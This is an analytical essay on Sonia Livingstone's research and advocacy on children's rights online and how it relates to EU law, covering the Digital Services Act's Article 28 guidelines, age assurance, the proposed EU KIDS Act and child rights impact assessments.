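# Sonia Livingstone on EU Regulation of Children Online: the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

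## Who Sonia Livingstone is and which EU rules she addresses

Sonia Livingstone is a social psychologist at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). She studies how children use digital technology and advises governments and international bodies on the rights children have when they use it. Much of her recent work relates to two European Union laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets duties for online intermediaries such as social media platforms, with the heaviest duties for the largest. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others according to their risk. Livingstone and her co-authors judge such rules by whether they serve all of children's rights, including but not limited to safety.

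Livingstone seldom writes alone about EU law. Most of the relevant texts have several authors or are credited only to an organisation, so it matters which organisations she belongs to and who else runs them.

### The network, the centre and the UN panel

Livingstone founded EU Kids Online, a network of researchers who have studied children's internet use across Europe since 2006. She coordinated the network from LSE until 2014, with funding from the European Commission's Safer Internet programme. For its 2010 survey, interviewers spoke to 25,142 children aged 9 to 16, and to one parent of each, in 25 countries, according to EU Kids Online's *About the project*. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *EU Kids Online* reports that the institute, a media research body in Hamburg, ran the network from 2014, and that Elisabeth Staksrud of the University of Oslo has coordinated it since 2022.

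Livingstone still writes with the network. She, Staksrud and five others wrote its latest full survey, EU Kids Online (2026), which covers 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries. The share of children who had been bothered or upset by something online in the past month rose from 7% in 2020 to 23%. Livingstone, who usually discusses harms and benefits together, drew attention to that rise and in the same comment stressed the social and informational benefits children get from going online.

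When the Commission funds research that then informs its own policy, it raises a question about the independence of that research. In *'Knowledge enhancement'*, an early paper on this question, Livingstone (2013) used her own network as a case to discuss the risks as well as the opportunities of evidence-based policy.

Livingstone also directs the Digital Futures for Children centre, which brings a different sort of dependence. LSE runs the centre jointly with the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online. The centre lists 5Rights and LSE's Department of Media and Communications as its funders. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, founded 5Rights and also chairs the centre. The partners are open about the arrangement. 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights-LSE Research Centre to Shape Digital Futures for Children* reports that, at the launch, Livingstone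 presented combining LSE's research capacity with 5Rights' advocacy as the centre's purpose. The centre's stated aims include supporting "an evidence base for advocacy".

5Rights, the centre's co-funder, campaigned for years for strong Article 28 guidelines, the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2025 on how platforms should protect minors. In *Final DSA guidelines deliver historic win for children's rights online*, 5Rights Foundation credits that campaign with shaping the text from start to finish, though this is a campaigner's account of its own influence.

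None of this makes the centre's findings wrong. 5Rights also takes no money from technology companies or their charitable arms, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Transparency*. But the charity wants stricter duties for platforms, so any conclusion by the centre's researchers that such duties work needs confirmation from somebody else. For example, 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary* (2026), an open letter to governments, states that age-appropriate design "delivers concrete, measurable improvements to children's experiences", and the only source it cites for this is a 2024 report from the centre. Other claims are easier to check, because anyone can compare the centre's reading of a law with the statute, and the large European surveys come from a network with its own coordinator in Oslo.

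Her third affiliation, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has no formal link to the EU. The General Assembly appointed her in February 2026 as one of 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Members serve in a personal capacity, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, so she does not speak there for LSE, the centre or the United Kingdom. Leila Minkara, of the United Nations Information Center in Washington, gives the term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, with a report due every year. Livingstone sits in the working group on human rights, information and democracy and wants the panel to consult children around the world, according to *Protecting children in the age of AI*, an interview from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The panel assesses evidence and has no say over how the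 EU applies the AI Act.

### All the rights, until 18

Livingstone starts from the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which she notes in *Embedding children's rights in the digital environment* applies from birth to 18. A 17-year-old therefore has the same rights as a seven-year-old, though the two will use them very differently. In *How can we make the internet safe for children in practice*, Livingstone (2023) sorts these rights into protection, provision and participation. Protection means freedom from harm and exploitation, provision covers what a child needs to develop, such as education and health care, and participation covers speaking, meeting others and having a say. She therefore thinks a law that only keeps children safe can still fail them. For example, a government that closed the internet to everyone under 18 would do well on protection but badly on provision and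 participation.

The Convention predates the web, so in 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, explained how it applies online in *General comment No. 25*. The Committee first held two rounds of consultation with states and experts, and a separate one with 709 children in 28 countries. It reads every other right through four principles: non-discrimination; the best interests of the child; the right to life, survival and development; and respect for the child's views. A general comment interprets a treaty and is not itself binding law, but the Convention does have a route into EU law. *How the EU Safeguards Children's Rights in the Digital Environment* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, traces it through Article 24 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as taking up the Convention's principal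 rights.

In 2017 Livingstone, Gerison Lansdown and Amanda Third argued for a general comment on digital media in a report for the Children's Commissioner for England. Livingstone then helped draft General comment No. 25. In a later book chapter, *Children vs adults*, Livingstone, Third and Lansdown (2024) describe the drafting as a negotiation over "adultist" habits in internet governance. 5Rights chaired the steering committee, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of General comment No. 25*. EU Kids Online, which urges the Commission to follow the comment as the "gold standard", is a network Livingstone founded, so it is recommending a text she helped draft. But the comment's authority does not depend on her own, because the Committee adopted it.

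Parental monitoring shows how safety can conflict with other rights. Suppose a father installs software on his daughter's phone that records her searches and blocks pages about sex or suicide. It may spare her some ugly material, but it may also stop her from reaching a helpline, a danger the Committee points out. If she is afraid of her father, the record of her searches puts her at risk. The Committee does not rule such tools out, but it wants monitoring to be proportionate and to loosen as the child matures. It also wants online counselling services not to require parental consent. In its 2026 survey, EU Kids Online found parents relying more on technical controls, while the share of children whose parents talk to them about what they do online fell from 66% to 50% in six years.

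"As the child matures" expresses the principle of *evolving capacities*, that protection and autonomy should change as a child's abilities develop. The Committee adds that competence grows unevenly, so a 12-year-old may handle strangers in a game sensibly and have no idea what an advertiser knows about her. Age is therefore a poor guide to a child's abilities. *There is no right age!* (Livingstone and Ringmar Sylwander, 2025) makes this point in its title. But legislators have to write a rule for millions of children whom no platform can assess individually, and the principle does not specify an age. This makes enforcement difficult, and the problem recurs whenever EU politicians discuss age limits.

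Under Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the child's best interests must be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. A company or ministry can easily announce that it knows what is best and do nothing more. In *The best interests of the child in the digital environment*, Livingstone, Cantwell and colleagues (2024) found people using the phrase as a substitute for the full range of rights, or to justify one rule for every child. They argue that there is usually no need to invoke it, because the duty is to respect all the rights in the Convention. A formal determination of best interests is for cases where a child's rights conflict with one another or where other people's claims threaten them. The state has to make that determination, and companies have to act on it.

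In that report, Kidron and her four co-authors overstate what the DSA requires. They write that it "requires businesses to put children's best interests at the heart of their provision", and quote recital 89 in support. But a recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duty by itself, and this one concerns only the very largest platforms and search engines, which "should take into account" the best interests of minors.

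The more practical idea is *child rights by design*, which means building all of children's rights, including play and participation, into a product from the start. Livingstone and Kruakae Pothong, a researcher at 5Rights, developed it in the Digital Futures Commission, the project that preceded the centre. They mapped every article of the Convention and every provision of General comment No. 25, drew on about 100 policy documents, and reduced this material to 11 principles, with questions for designers to ask at each stage of their work. In *Child Rights by Design* (2023), a Joan Ganz Cooney Center post introducing the toolkit, they complain that innovators and policymakers attend to the "hygiene" factors of safety and security, and sometimes to privacy, but tend to neglect children's civil rights and freedoms. They later made much the same criticism of EU rules.

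### The two laws in outline

The DSA applies to online intermediaries that serve people in the EU, and their duties depend on the size and type of service. Article 28, the main provision for children, requires online platforms that minors can use to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. BIPT's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidelines on protection of minors online* (2025) explains that micro and small enterprises are exempt. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to the rights of the child. The Commission supervises how these platforms meet the extra duties. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators handle most of the rest, and fines can reach 6% of a provider's global annual turnover, as RPC's *EU Commission seeks feedback on guidelines for the protection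 of minors online* (2025) notes.

According to *How the EU Safeguards Children's Rights in the Digital Environment*, the Commission's original proposal for the DSA mentioned children only a few times and had no Article 28, and most of the references to children were added while the Council and the European Parliament were amending the text. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the EU KIDS Act, which would restrict younger children's access to some services.

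The AI Act works more like product safety law. It binds providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use them. A school that buys software to mark exams can be a deployer. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, while the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A few provisions concern children. The Act bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. It also classes certain uses in education as high-risk, and providers of high-risk systems must consider whether their systems are likely to harm people under 18.

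Parliament wanted the DSA's third recital to mention both the Convention and General comment No. 25, but the adopted recital refers only to the EU Charter. Recital 48 of the AI Act mentions both the Convention and the comment. Yet the Cambridge chapter finds more for children in the DSA, which it describes as holding "great promise" if regulators enforce it, than in the AI Act, whose potential it calls "less clear and certain".

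### How her views reach the EU, and whose views they are

Sonia Livingstone's LSE staff profile lists the Commission and the Parliament among the bodies she has advised. The Commission has also funded her research on young people's digital skills, their online lives and age assurance (methods of establishing a user's age). Her co-author Kim Ringmar Sylwander, a researcher at the centre, is also an expert adviser to the Commission, according to the biographical note to an article they wrote with Atabey.

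EU Kids Online has also taken part in consultations, answering the Commission's call for evidence on the Article 28 guidelines and later commenting on the draft. It welcomed much of the draft and proposed ways to strengthen it. LSE's repository lists the second response, *Feedback on the guidelines pursuant to Article 28(4) DSA* (2025), under the network's name, with no individual authors, so it is evidence of the network's views. Livingstone may well agree with all of it, but it can't be quoted as hers, and neither can the network's statement against banning children from social media.

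In *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media*, Staksrud, Livingstone and Ólafsson (2026) conclude that the findings of a survey of 29,169 children point towards child rights by design. In LSE's press release about the report, *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities*, Livingstone says that bans will restrict opportunities children value, and that it is time to regulate services "in ways that respect all of children's rights".

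She also signed the open letter of March 2026 as an individual, while the centre and 5Rights signed as organisations. The letter makes ten requests to governments, including age assurance, mandatory child rights impact assessments (reviews of how a product affects each of children's rights) and protection for everyone under 18.

A team of seven wrote the network's report *European children's use and understanding of generative AI* (Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2026), and Livingstone is not one of them. Her role is easy to mistake because the UN interview describes it as a report she contributed to, and LSE quotes her on its findings as the network's founder.

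## Article 28 of the Digital Services Act: protective design, age checks and age limits

Article 28 has four paragraphs. The first requires online platforms that minors can use to give them "a high level of privacy, safety, and security", by means that are suitable and proportionate. The second bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Under the third, none of these obligations requires a platform to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The fourth lets the Commission issue guidelines on the first.

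Privacy, safety and security are the "hygiene" factors that Livingstone and Pothong complained get most of the attention. If a video platform removed comments, messages and uploads from every account held by someone under 18, its young users would be safer but would lose most of their means of expressing themselves there. Only the word "proportionate" in the first paragraph of Article 28 weighs against such a measure. In its *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), the European Commission interprets that word broadly, so that a platform has to consider how a protective measure affects all of a child's rights, including expression, information and participation. From Livingstone's point of view this is a real but limited gain, because the other rights restrict how a platform may protect children without obliging it to offer them anything.

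The advertising ban covers only advertisements based on profiling. A platform can still show a 14-year-old an advertisement for football boots because she is watching a football video, but it can't choose the advertisement from a record of what she has watched and clicked. The ban also applies only once the platform is reasonably certain that she is a minor. Article 28(3) doesn't require the platform to collect more data to find out, so a platform that earns money from profiling has some reason to avoid learning which users are minors.

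The general duty in the first paragraph is harder to avoid. A platform counts as accessible to minors if its terms allow them to use it, if it is aimed at them or mostly used by them, or if the provider otherwise knows that some of its users are minors. The European Commission adds that a provider can reasonably be expected to know this if, for instance, its service is known to appeal to minors or resembles others that they use. A pornography site cannot avoid the duty just by writing "over 18s only" in its terms. The Commission's consultation draft of May 2025 would have covered such a site whenever under-18s got in. The final version covers it if it has no effective measures to keep them out, which gives sites an incentive to check ages.

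### What the guidelines ask for

Much of the guidance is about default settings, on the reasoning that most users never change them. Only people a minor has accepted should be able to see the minor's posts or send them messages, and nobody should be able to download or take screenshots of what the minor uploads. Location, camera and microphone should be off by default, as should autoplay, push notifications, read receipts, "streaks" and counts of likes, which the Commission groups among features that may encourage excessive use. Minors can change many of these settings, and platforms should give them more control as they mature. Some protections apply whatever the minor chooses. For example, strangers should never be able to find or contact a minor's account easily.

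The European Commission distinguishes between two kinds of signal used by recommender systems, the software that decides what appears in a feed. The time a 13-year-old spends on a video about dieting is an implicit signal, and a system built on such signals will offer her more videos like it. Selecting "show me less" is an explicit signal. The Commission says platforms should prioritise explicit signals and use implicit ones only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests. Platforms should not draw on what she does elsewhere on the internet, and they should let her reset her feed completely. They should also prevent recommendations that could harm her, particularly through repetition.

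The section on commercial practices covers selling that a child may not recognise as selling. This includes virtual currencies that obscure an item's price in real money and hidden advertising by influencers. Under this section, platforms should also not expose children to chatbots that nudge them towards purchases. More generally, AI features should not start automatically, and minors should be able to turn them off easily.

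The Commission's guidelines are not binding in the way Article 28 is. The Commission declares that it will apply them to the cases they describe. This limits its discretion and should make it awkward for the Commission to pursue a platform for following the guidelines. But following them in full doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 28. National regulators "may also draw inspiration" from them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

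EU Kids Online submitted feedback on the draft in June 2025. In the final text, the European Commission states that companies should not carry out formal determinations of a child's best interests, citing the 2024 report that Livingstone wrote with Cantwell and others for the Digital Futures for Children centre. When it defines age assurance and rejects self-declaration, it cites a research report by Shaffique and Simone van der Hof, which the Commission itself published. Van der Hof, a law professor at Leiden, has written with Livingstone on age assurance. These citations show that the drafters knew the work, but not that they would have written something different without it.

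### The argument over age assurance

*Children's Rights and Online Age Assurance Systems* (Livingstone, Nair and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that a website operator cannot see that a customer is a child, as staff in a shop or cinema can. If a product harms children, it may be legitimate to keep them away from it, but somebody then has to establish who is a child.

European law already requires age assurance in some cases. Some rules are strict. Gambling sites, for example, typically may not serve minors and must verify age. Other rules depend on risk, and the authors put Article 28 among them, since it may require age assurance where that is an adequate way to deal with a risk to children. But the law seldom specifies how a check should work, so companies are unsure what would satisfy it. The most common method is still to ask users their age and believe the answer. Children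 can easily get round that, so age assurance often fails to protect them.

Livingstone and colleagues then consider how age assurance affects children's other rights, and they object to exclusion as well as to bad technology. To find the children, a platform may have to check everybody. Adults object on grounds of privacy and free expression, and the authors point out that children have those rights too. The way companies now run checks also puts at risk children's rights to non-discrimination, to be heard and to a remedy. The authors find age assurance problematic when companies use it simply to keep children out, but acceptable in principle as one part of a service designed around children's rights.

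The evidence for the first half of this argument is getting old. It comes from three 2021 studies. One compared the laws of the 27 member states and the UK, another simulated a child's path through websites and apps, and the third was a rapid review that kept 61 of 1,656 search results. They describe a period when self-declaration was the norm and regulators had given little guidance, so they can't show that newer methods fail. The guidelines have since filled part of the gap. They set accuracy, reliability, robustness, intrusiveness and risk of discrimination as the criteria for any method, and state that self-declaration falls short. The article would allow it for low-risk services. The worry about rights is less dated, because effective checks exclude more people.

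The guidelines set out two acceptable kinds of age check. Age verification relies on an identity document or another verified source, and the European Commission considers it proportionate for uses such as pornography and gambling. Age estimation infers a likely age, for example from a user's face or behaviour, and the Commission accepts it where a service poses medium risks or sets a minimum age below 18. To illustrate the weakness of estimation, the Commission invents a platform, SadMedia, which admits users from 13 and relies on a model with a two-year margin of error, so an 11-year-old can pass the check and a 14-year-old can fail it.

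Age estimation may also interfere more with users' rights than verification does, according to comments on the draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Verification can be limited to one fact about a person, whereas estimation may require a platform to profile its users on a large scale to work out which are probably minors. In the final guidelines, the Commission accepts that a less accurate method may process more personal data. It still recommends estimation in the cases that concern most teenagers, who want to join services with a minimum age of about 13 and often have no official way to prove they are old enough.

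The EDPB also wanted the guidelines to state that measures under Article 28 must comply with data protection law, and that only data protection authorities can judge whether they do. The final text partly does this in a footnote, which says that following the guidelines doesn't amount to compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and encourages regulators to cooperate with the data protection authorities.

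Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, a legal scholar, argues in the DSA Observatory's *The Commission's approach to age assurance* that the guidelines overstate how proportionate age verification and estimation are, and that they sideline key data protection concerns. The text of the guidelines offers support for her first point. In one passage, the Commission tells platforms always to assess whether a less far-reaching measure would do before they restrict access by age. In a later passage, it lists circumstances in which it already considers age verification proportionate, including any case where EU or national law sets a minimum age for social media. It is hard to see what would be left for the platform to assess in that case.

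She also thinks the Commission missed an opportunity to spell out what privacy-preserving design for all users would mean. This seems to me the more promising objection for anyone who shares Livingstone's aims. If every account blocked strangers and had autoplay off by default, a platform could protect 13-year-olds in those respects without knowing which users were 13. Gambling and pornography services would still need age checks. The guidelines encourage platforms to extend their measures to all users, but only in one general paragraph.

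To protect privacy, the Commission favours "double-blind" age verification, in which the platform learns only that a user is above a threshold and the body that issued the proof doesn't learn where the user presents it. Livingstone and colleagues saw advantages in a similar arrangement, with age tokens stored on the user's device. Double-blind verification would also ease the tension with Article 28's third paragraph, since the platform would receive almost no new data. As the guidelines describe it, the EU's own verification app can prove that someone is 18 or older, but it can prove a lower age only in countries that have a valid way to attest one.

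### What children think of age bans

Staksrud and colleagues surveyed 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 European countries between April 2025 and April 2026. When asked about age-based restrictions, 33% said they would feel safer online, 45% disagreed, and about a fifth did neither. The survey also found that 45% say a ban would limit their freedom, which LSE's news item about the report incorrectly described as a majority.

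Opinions like these show what children value and what they expect to lose, and under the Convention governments have to take children's views seriously whether or not those views are correct. They may also help predict how willingly children will comply. But they can't show whether a ban works, because children may be wrong about whether they would feel safer, and feeling safe is different from being safe. To find out, researchers would have to follow children before and after a ban, ideally comparing them with children in a country without one.

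Staksrud and colleagues say that the rest of the survey has the same limitation. It records what children encounter, but it can't establish whether social media harms them or whether children who are already struggling seek out certain content. Only 48% of the children said they felt safe online, and up to one in five had come across some form of problematic content made by other users. Staksrud and colleagues conclude that access to social media is neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, and that bans might reduce some risks for some younger children but would take important opportunities away from children.

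That downside is plausible, though the survey doesn't measure it. Talking to friends was the most frequent online activity, and much of that may happen in messaging apps that a social media ban wouldn't cover. The authors also say that the findings "clearly point to" safety by design or child rights by design, as set out in the Article 28 guidelines. I don't think they do, at least not clearly. The survey didn't compare well-designed services with badly designed ones, so doubts about bans are not evidence that design works better.

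The European Commission's *Commission survey shows children want better rules to ensure digital fairness* (2026) reports that 48% of almost 5,000 children wanted rules on addictive design in a separate survey, which the Commission ran in April 2026 through its own participation platform. This is again evidence of what children want, and children who take part in an EU consultation platform may be unusually interested in policy.

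### The EU KIDS Act

EU Kids Online has cautioned against outright bans in a statement, but politicians have moved towards restricting access. The European Parliament wants a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Parliament added that age checks don't relieve platforms of their duty to make their products safe.

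On 13 July 2026 an expert panel set up to advise the Commission proposed a lower limit. *Ursula von der Leyen pledges EU-wide social media ban for children* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the panel wanted to keep children under 13 off "social media plus", which includes video games and AI chatbots with similar features, and would let national governments set higher limits as a precaution. The panel's co-chairs were Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist, and Maria Melchior, an epidemiologist. Its 156-page report also set out a "safe by design" plan, according to *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026). *Under-13s shouldn't be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (MLex, 2026) reports that the panel would also shift the burden of proof to providers.

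The European Commission adopted its proposal for the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes the central rule as a limit on "autonomous account creation" by children under 15 on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. From 15, a teenager could open an account alone. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, explains the rules for younger children. Children of 13 and 14 could use social media only through a "mini account" that a parent sets up within the parent's own account, with limited contacts and at most an hour a day. Children under 13 could not have an account, but they could watch child-friendly video services through a tool that the provider must build and the parent controls.

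Besides social media, the proposal covers AI chatbots, games and app stores, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, which also reports that large technology companies would have to prove that their services are safe by design. Accounts of the chatbot rule differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, says that it would switch off AI chatbots for minors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described a narrower rule, under which chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Under the guidelines, by contrast, a platform may offer a chatbot to a 12-year-old if it has assessed the risks and doesn't push the child to use it. Fines under the proposal could reach 6%, the same ceiling as in the DSA.

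It is not yet law. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it, and Parliament's preferred age is a year higher.

### For and against a limit

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in July that the evidence increasingly supported a minimum age (Ormiston, 2026). I think a better argument is that the current limits don't keep younger children off platforms. Major platforms commonly set a minimum age of 13 in their terms, yet in the six countries where Staksrud and colleagues report the figure, 34% of children aged 9 to 11 had a social media profile. A statutory age with real checks would give regulators a simple rule to enforce, whereas requiring "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" invites years of dispute about each feature. The European Commission adds that one age across the EU would replace differing national rules and give all children similar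 protection.

Some children's rights organisations agree. Eurochild, a European network of such organisations, welcomed the proposal in October 2026 as "a necessary step". A commitment to children's rights therefore doesn't settle the question of age limits by itself. Livingstone's comment that bans will restrict opportunities children value came with the survey and was about bans in general, not a response to the KIDS Act. The children also answered before the Commission published the proposal, so they were not judging mini accounts.

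The 34% figure also weakens the case for the limit. Many of those children have already got past one age rule, some perhaps with a parent's help, and a new rule will keep them out only if the checks are much better. Those checks have to work at ages 13 and 15, when not all children have proof of age and mistakes in age estimation matter most.

Another difficulty is that the mini account depends on a parent who will set it up and supervise it, and not every child has one. An hourly cap also adds another technical control, when EU Kids Online has already found that parents increasingly rely on such controls and fewer of them talk to their children about life online. The cap may do some good, but it does not make those conversations more likely.

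An age limit would also affect some children more than others. Staksrud and colleagues found that children from poorer homes were twice as likely as better-off children to look for new contacts online or share information publicly with people they had never met. They were also more likely to search for information about mental health. These children may therefore benefit most from protection, but they may also be harmed most if it cuts them off from help.

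France's legislature passed a ban on social media for under-15s, but the Constitutional Council struck it down. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Council found that the ban restricted freedom of expression in a way that was not appropriate, necessary or proportionate, and that the law lacked the safeguards needed to protect privacy in the resulting age checks. The ruling doesn't bind the EU, and the KIDS Act is more graduated than a flat ban. But the EU Charter protects the same two rights, so the Court of Justice may well face both questions if the proposal becomes law.

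## Assessing risks to children: platform duties and child rights impact assessment

An age limit determines only who may open an account. Under the DSA, companies must themselves investigate how their services affect the children who use them. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Article 28 guidelines add a risk review for every online platform that minors can use, apart from small firms that are exempt.

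### The two procedures

A very large platform must assess its systemic risks once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It must identify the risks that arise from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it, and usually assesses them by severity and probability. The risks listed in the law include negative effects on the rights of the child and on the protection of minors. The company must also consider how its recommender, advertising and moderation systems influence each risk. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as age verification, parental controls or tools that let minors report abuse. Independent auditors check its compliance, and it publishes both the assessment and the audit. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with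 the Commission, drew on assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines for its second annual report on systemic risks.

In the risk review set out by the European Commission, a platform first estimates how likely minors are to use its service. It then looks for possible effects on their privacy, safety and security, rates the level of risk (for instance, as low, medium or high) and considers how the service benefits their rights and well-being. Next, it lists the measures it already takes, identifies others it needs and chooses metrics to show whether they work. It should also check whether any measure would restrict the rights of children or other users too much. Children should have a say in the review, and the platform should repeat it at least once a year and publish the outcome.

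The Commission also wants platforms to take precautions when there is a reasonable indication that a feature puts children at risk, and to keep them in place until there is evidence that the feature is not harmful. A company that accepted this could no longer defend a feature merely by pointing out that researchers disagree about it.

A very large platform may carry out the review as part of its systemic risk assessment, but the Commission warns that following the guidelines does not by itself satisfy Articles 34 and 35, which are binding.

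### From four Cs to five

For the risk review, platforms should use the 5C typology in the guidelines' annex: content, conduct, contact, consumer and cross-cutting risks. The European Commission credits this classification to the OECD and to "researchers", with a footnote for the latter that cites only *The 4Cs* (2021) by Livingstone and Mariya Stoilova. It credits the table of risks to the OECD alone, and cites Livingstone and Stoilova again for some extra cross-cutting risks, such as misuse of a platform. So the EU has adopted the OECD's typology, with Livingstone's as a supporting source.

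Livingstone and Stoilova's four Cs are content, contact, conduct and contract. The guidelines use the same names for the first three. A contract risk arises from the commercial terms a child accepts, often without knowing it, for instance by giving up personal data in exchange for a free service. The guidelines place such risks under "consumer", together with loot boxes (purchases in a game whose contents are a surprise) and overspending. The cross-cutting category covers risks that do not fit under a single heading, including AI chatbots, poor sleep and features that reveal a child's location.

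The boundaries between the categories are not firm. In the guidelines, conduct risks come from what minors do, and contact risks from interactions in which they are the victims, so cyberbullying appears under contact. Eurochild (2025), which recommends the 4Cs to platforms, calls cyberbullying a contact risk in one passage and a conduct risk in another. This inconsistency matters little if a company uses the typology as a checklist to avoid overlooking a type of risk, such as those children face as customers. But if two platforms classify the same kinds of incidents differently, their counts for each category are not comparable.

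### Risk is not harm

Many children encounter a risk online and come to no harm. Livingstone's survey research depends on this distinction. EU Kids Online asks children what they have come across and, separately, whether anything has bothered or upset them. The European Board for Digital Services makes the same distinction between a risk of harm and harm that has occurred, and adds that a platform must act on the risk. The DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a company can't wait until children have been harmed before it acts.

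The distinction affects what a platform has to count. Suppose 1,000 children see a long run of videos about extreme dieting, and 20 of them start skipping meals. If the platform counts only harm, it will probably find fewer than 20 cases, because children seldom report problems. Eurochild found that they don't trust reporting tools to work and often can't understand the language in them. If the platform treats all 1,000 as harmed, it may restrict material that was useful or harmless to most of them. It needs to know how many children saw the videos and how often, which it can find in its own logs. It also needs to know which children were harmed, and for that it has to ask children, for example through surveys like those Snap and Instagram already run.

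### Child rights impact assessment

Both EU procedures start from risk. A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) starts from the rights in the UN Convention, and asks how a proposal would help or hinder each of them. Governments were the first to use it, for laws and budgets. Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone (2021), in *Child Rights Impact Assessment*, examined whether technology companies could use it too. There is no single model, but they describe eight typical steps:

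1. Prepare core questions that cover the whole child and all of children's rights.
2. Screen the proposal to decide whether it needs a full assessment.
3. Find out what information exists and which departments hold it.
4. Gather evidence and consult children.
5. Predict the beneficial and harmful effects on children's rights.
6. Recommend changes or alternatives to whoever takes the decision.
7. Settle when and how to monitor the results.
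8. Publish a report that children can understand.

The authors want companies to do this early, while they can still change the product cheaply, and to check the actual effects afterwards.

In a hypothetical example not drawn from these studies, a video platform recommends videos to a 13-year-old girl and starts each one automatically. An assessor who has only a list of risks notes that autoplay could show her one dieting video after another (content), expose her to influencers' disguised advertising (consumer) and keep her up late (cross-cutting). He rates the risk as medium, switches autoplay off by default for minors, adds a reminder after an hour and ends the assessment.

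In a CRIA, the assessor would begin with the child's rights and talk to some 13-year-olds. He would notice that the recommendations depend on a record of everything the child has watched, which raises a privacy question even if every video is harmless. He might meet a boy who relies on autoplay because he has difficulty using his hands, and for whom the new default makes the service harder to use. Another child might say that a recommended video persuaded her to talk to someone about her depression. The assessor could then look for an alternative, such as autoplay that stops at the end of a playlist the child has chosen. He would also plan to check some months later whether children were watching less at night.

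After the CRIA, the platform might still turn autoplay off by default, as the Commission recommends. But it would also have identified the privacy problem, the disadvantage to the disabled boy and a possible better design. A thorough risk review under the guidelines would identify some of these too, because it covers the side effects of protective measures.

### Is the risk review a CRIA?

The charity 5Rights Foundation states in its *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) that the risk review "serves as a Child Rights Impact Assessment" (CRIA), citing paragraph 22 of the guidelines. That paragraph doesn't support the claim. In it, the European Commission says only that existing CRIA tools "can support providers in carrying out this review", and gives examples from UNICEF, the Dutch interior ministry and a European standards body. The Commission adds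 that it may issue its own CRIA tools.

The two procedures share several steps, including consultation with children, monitoring and publication. But the review, like Article 28, focuses on privacy, safety and security, and other rights play a smaller part in it. If a platform's recommender system ranked nearly all Estonian-language content very low, a CRIA could record a loss to Estonian children's right to information. The review has no obvious place for that loss, since nobody would be less safe. A platform can therefore do its review as a CRIA, but it can also follow the guidelines without doing one.

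The 5Rights Foundation is more cautious elsewhere in the same document. It points out that the guidelines leave several judgements about children's best interests to companies, which have interpreted that concept to suit themselves.

### CRIA in technology companies

In *Child rights impact assessment*, Livingstone and Pothong (2025) investigated how far technology companies use CRIA. They did desk research, interviewed product designers and developers, and reviewed current corporate practice. Companies often design for a generic user and forget that children may use the product or be affected by it. Livingstone and Pothong found good practice mostly among companies responding to data protection law and telecommunications companies that UNICEF and others had lobbied. Elsewhere they found many barriers, and companies that used CRIA had often done so only in part. Livingstone and Pothong recommend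 that governments, companies and other organisations work together to make CRIA more common and more effective.

Other work by the same researchers describes some of the barriers. Pothong and Livingstone (2024) argue in *Applying children's rights to digital products* that designers under commercial pressure need a compelling reason and a practical method to go beyond protection from risk. Mukherjee and colleagues add that businesses know little about children's rights and that many countries have no law requiring a child rights impact assessment.

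The finding about data protection law suggests that companies take assessment more seriously when a regulator enforces it. It doesn't prove this, because firms with strong legal departments may also be the most willing to assess their products. The finding is consistent with the call for mandatory CRIA in the open letter that Livingstone signed.

### What the platforms and the Board have reported

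Platforms published their first systemic risk assessments in November 2024. Eurochild's *Online platforms' risk assessment reports under the DSA fall short* examined those of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X and Snapchat. It found that they played down serious risks, paid little attention to addictive design and said almost nothing about children with disabilities or from disadvantaged homes. For example, TikTok rated widespread child sexual abuse material as "unlikely", although it had reported more than 850,000 suspected items to an American clearinghouse in 2023. The rating could still be right if TikTok removed the material before many people saw it, but TikTok would have to publish figures on how many people did see it before anyone could accept the rating.

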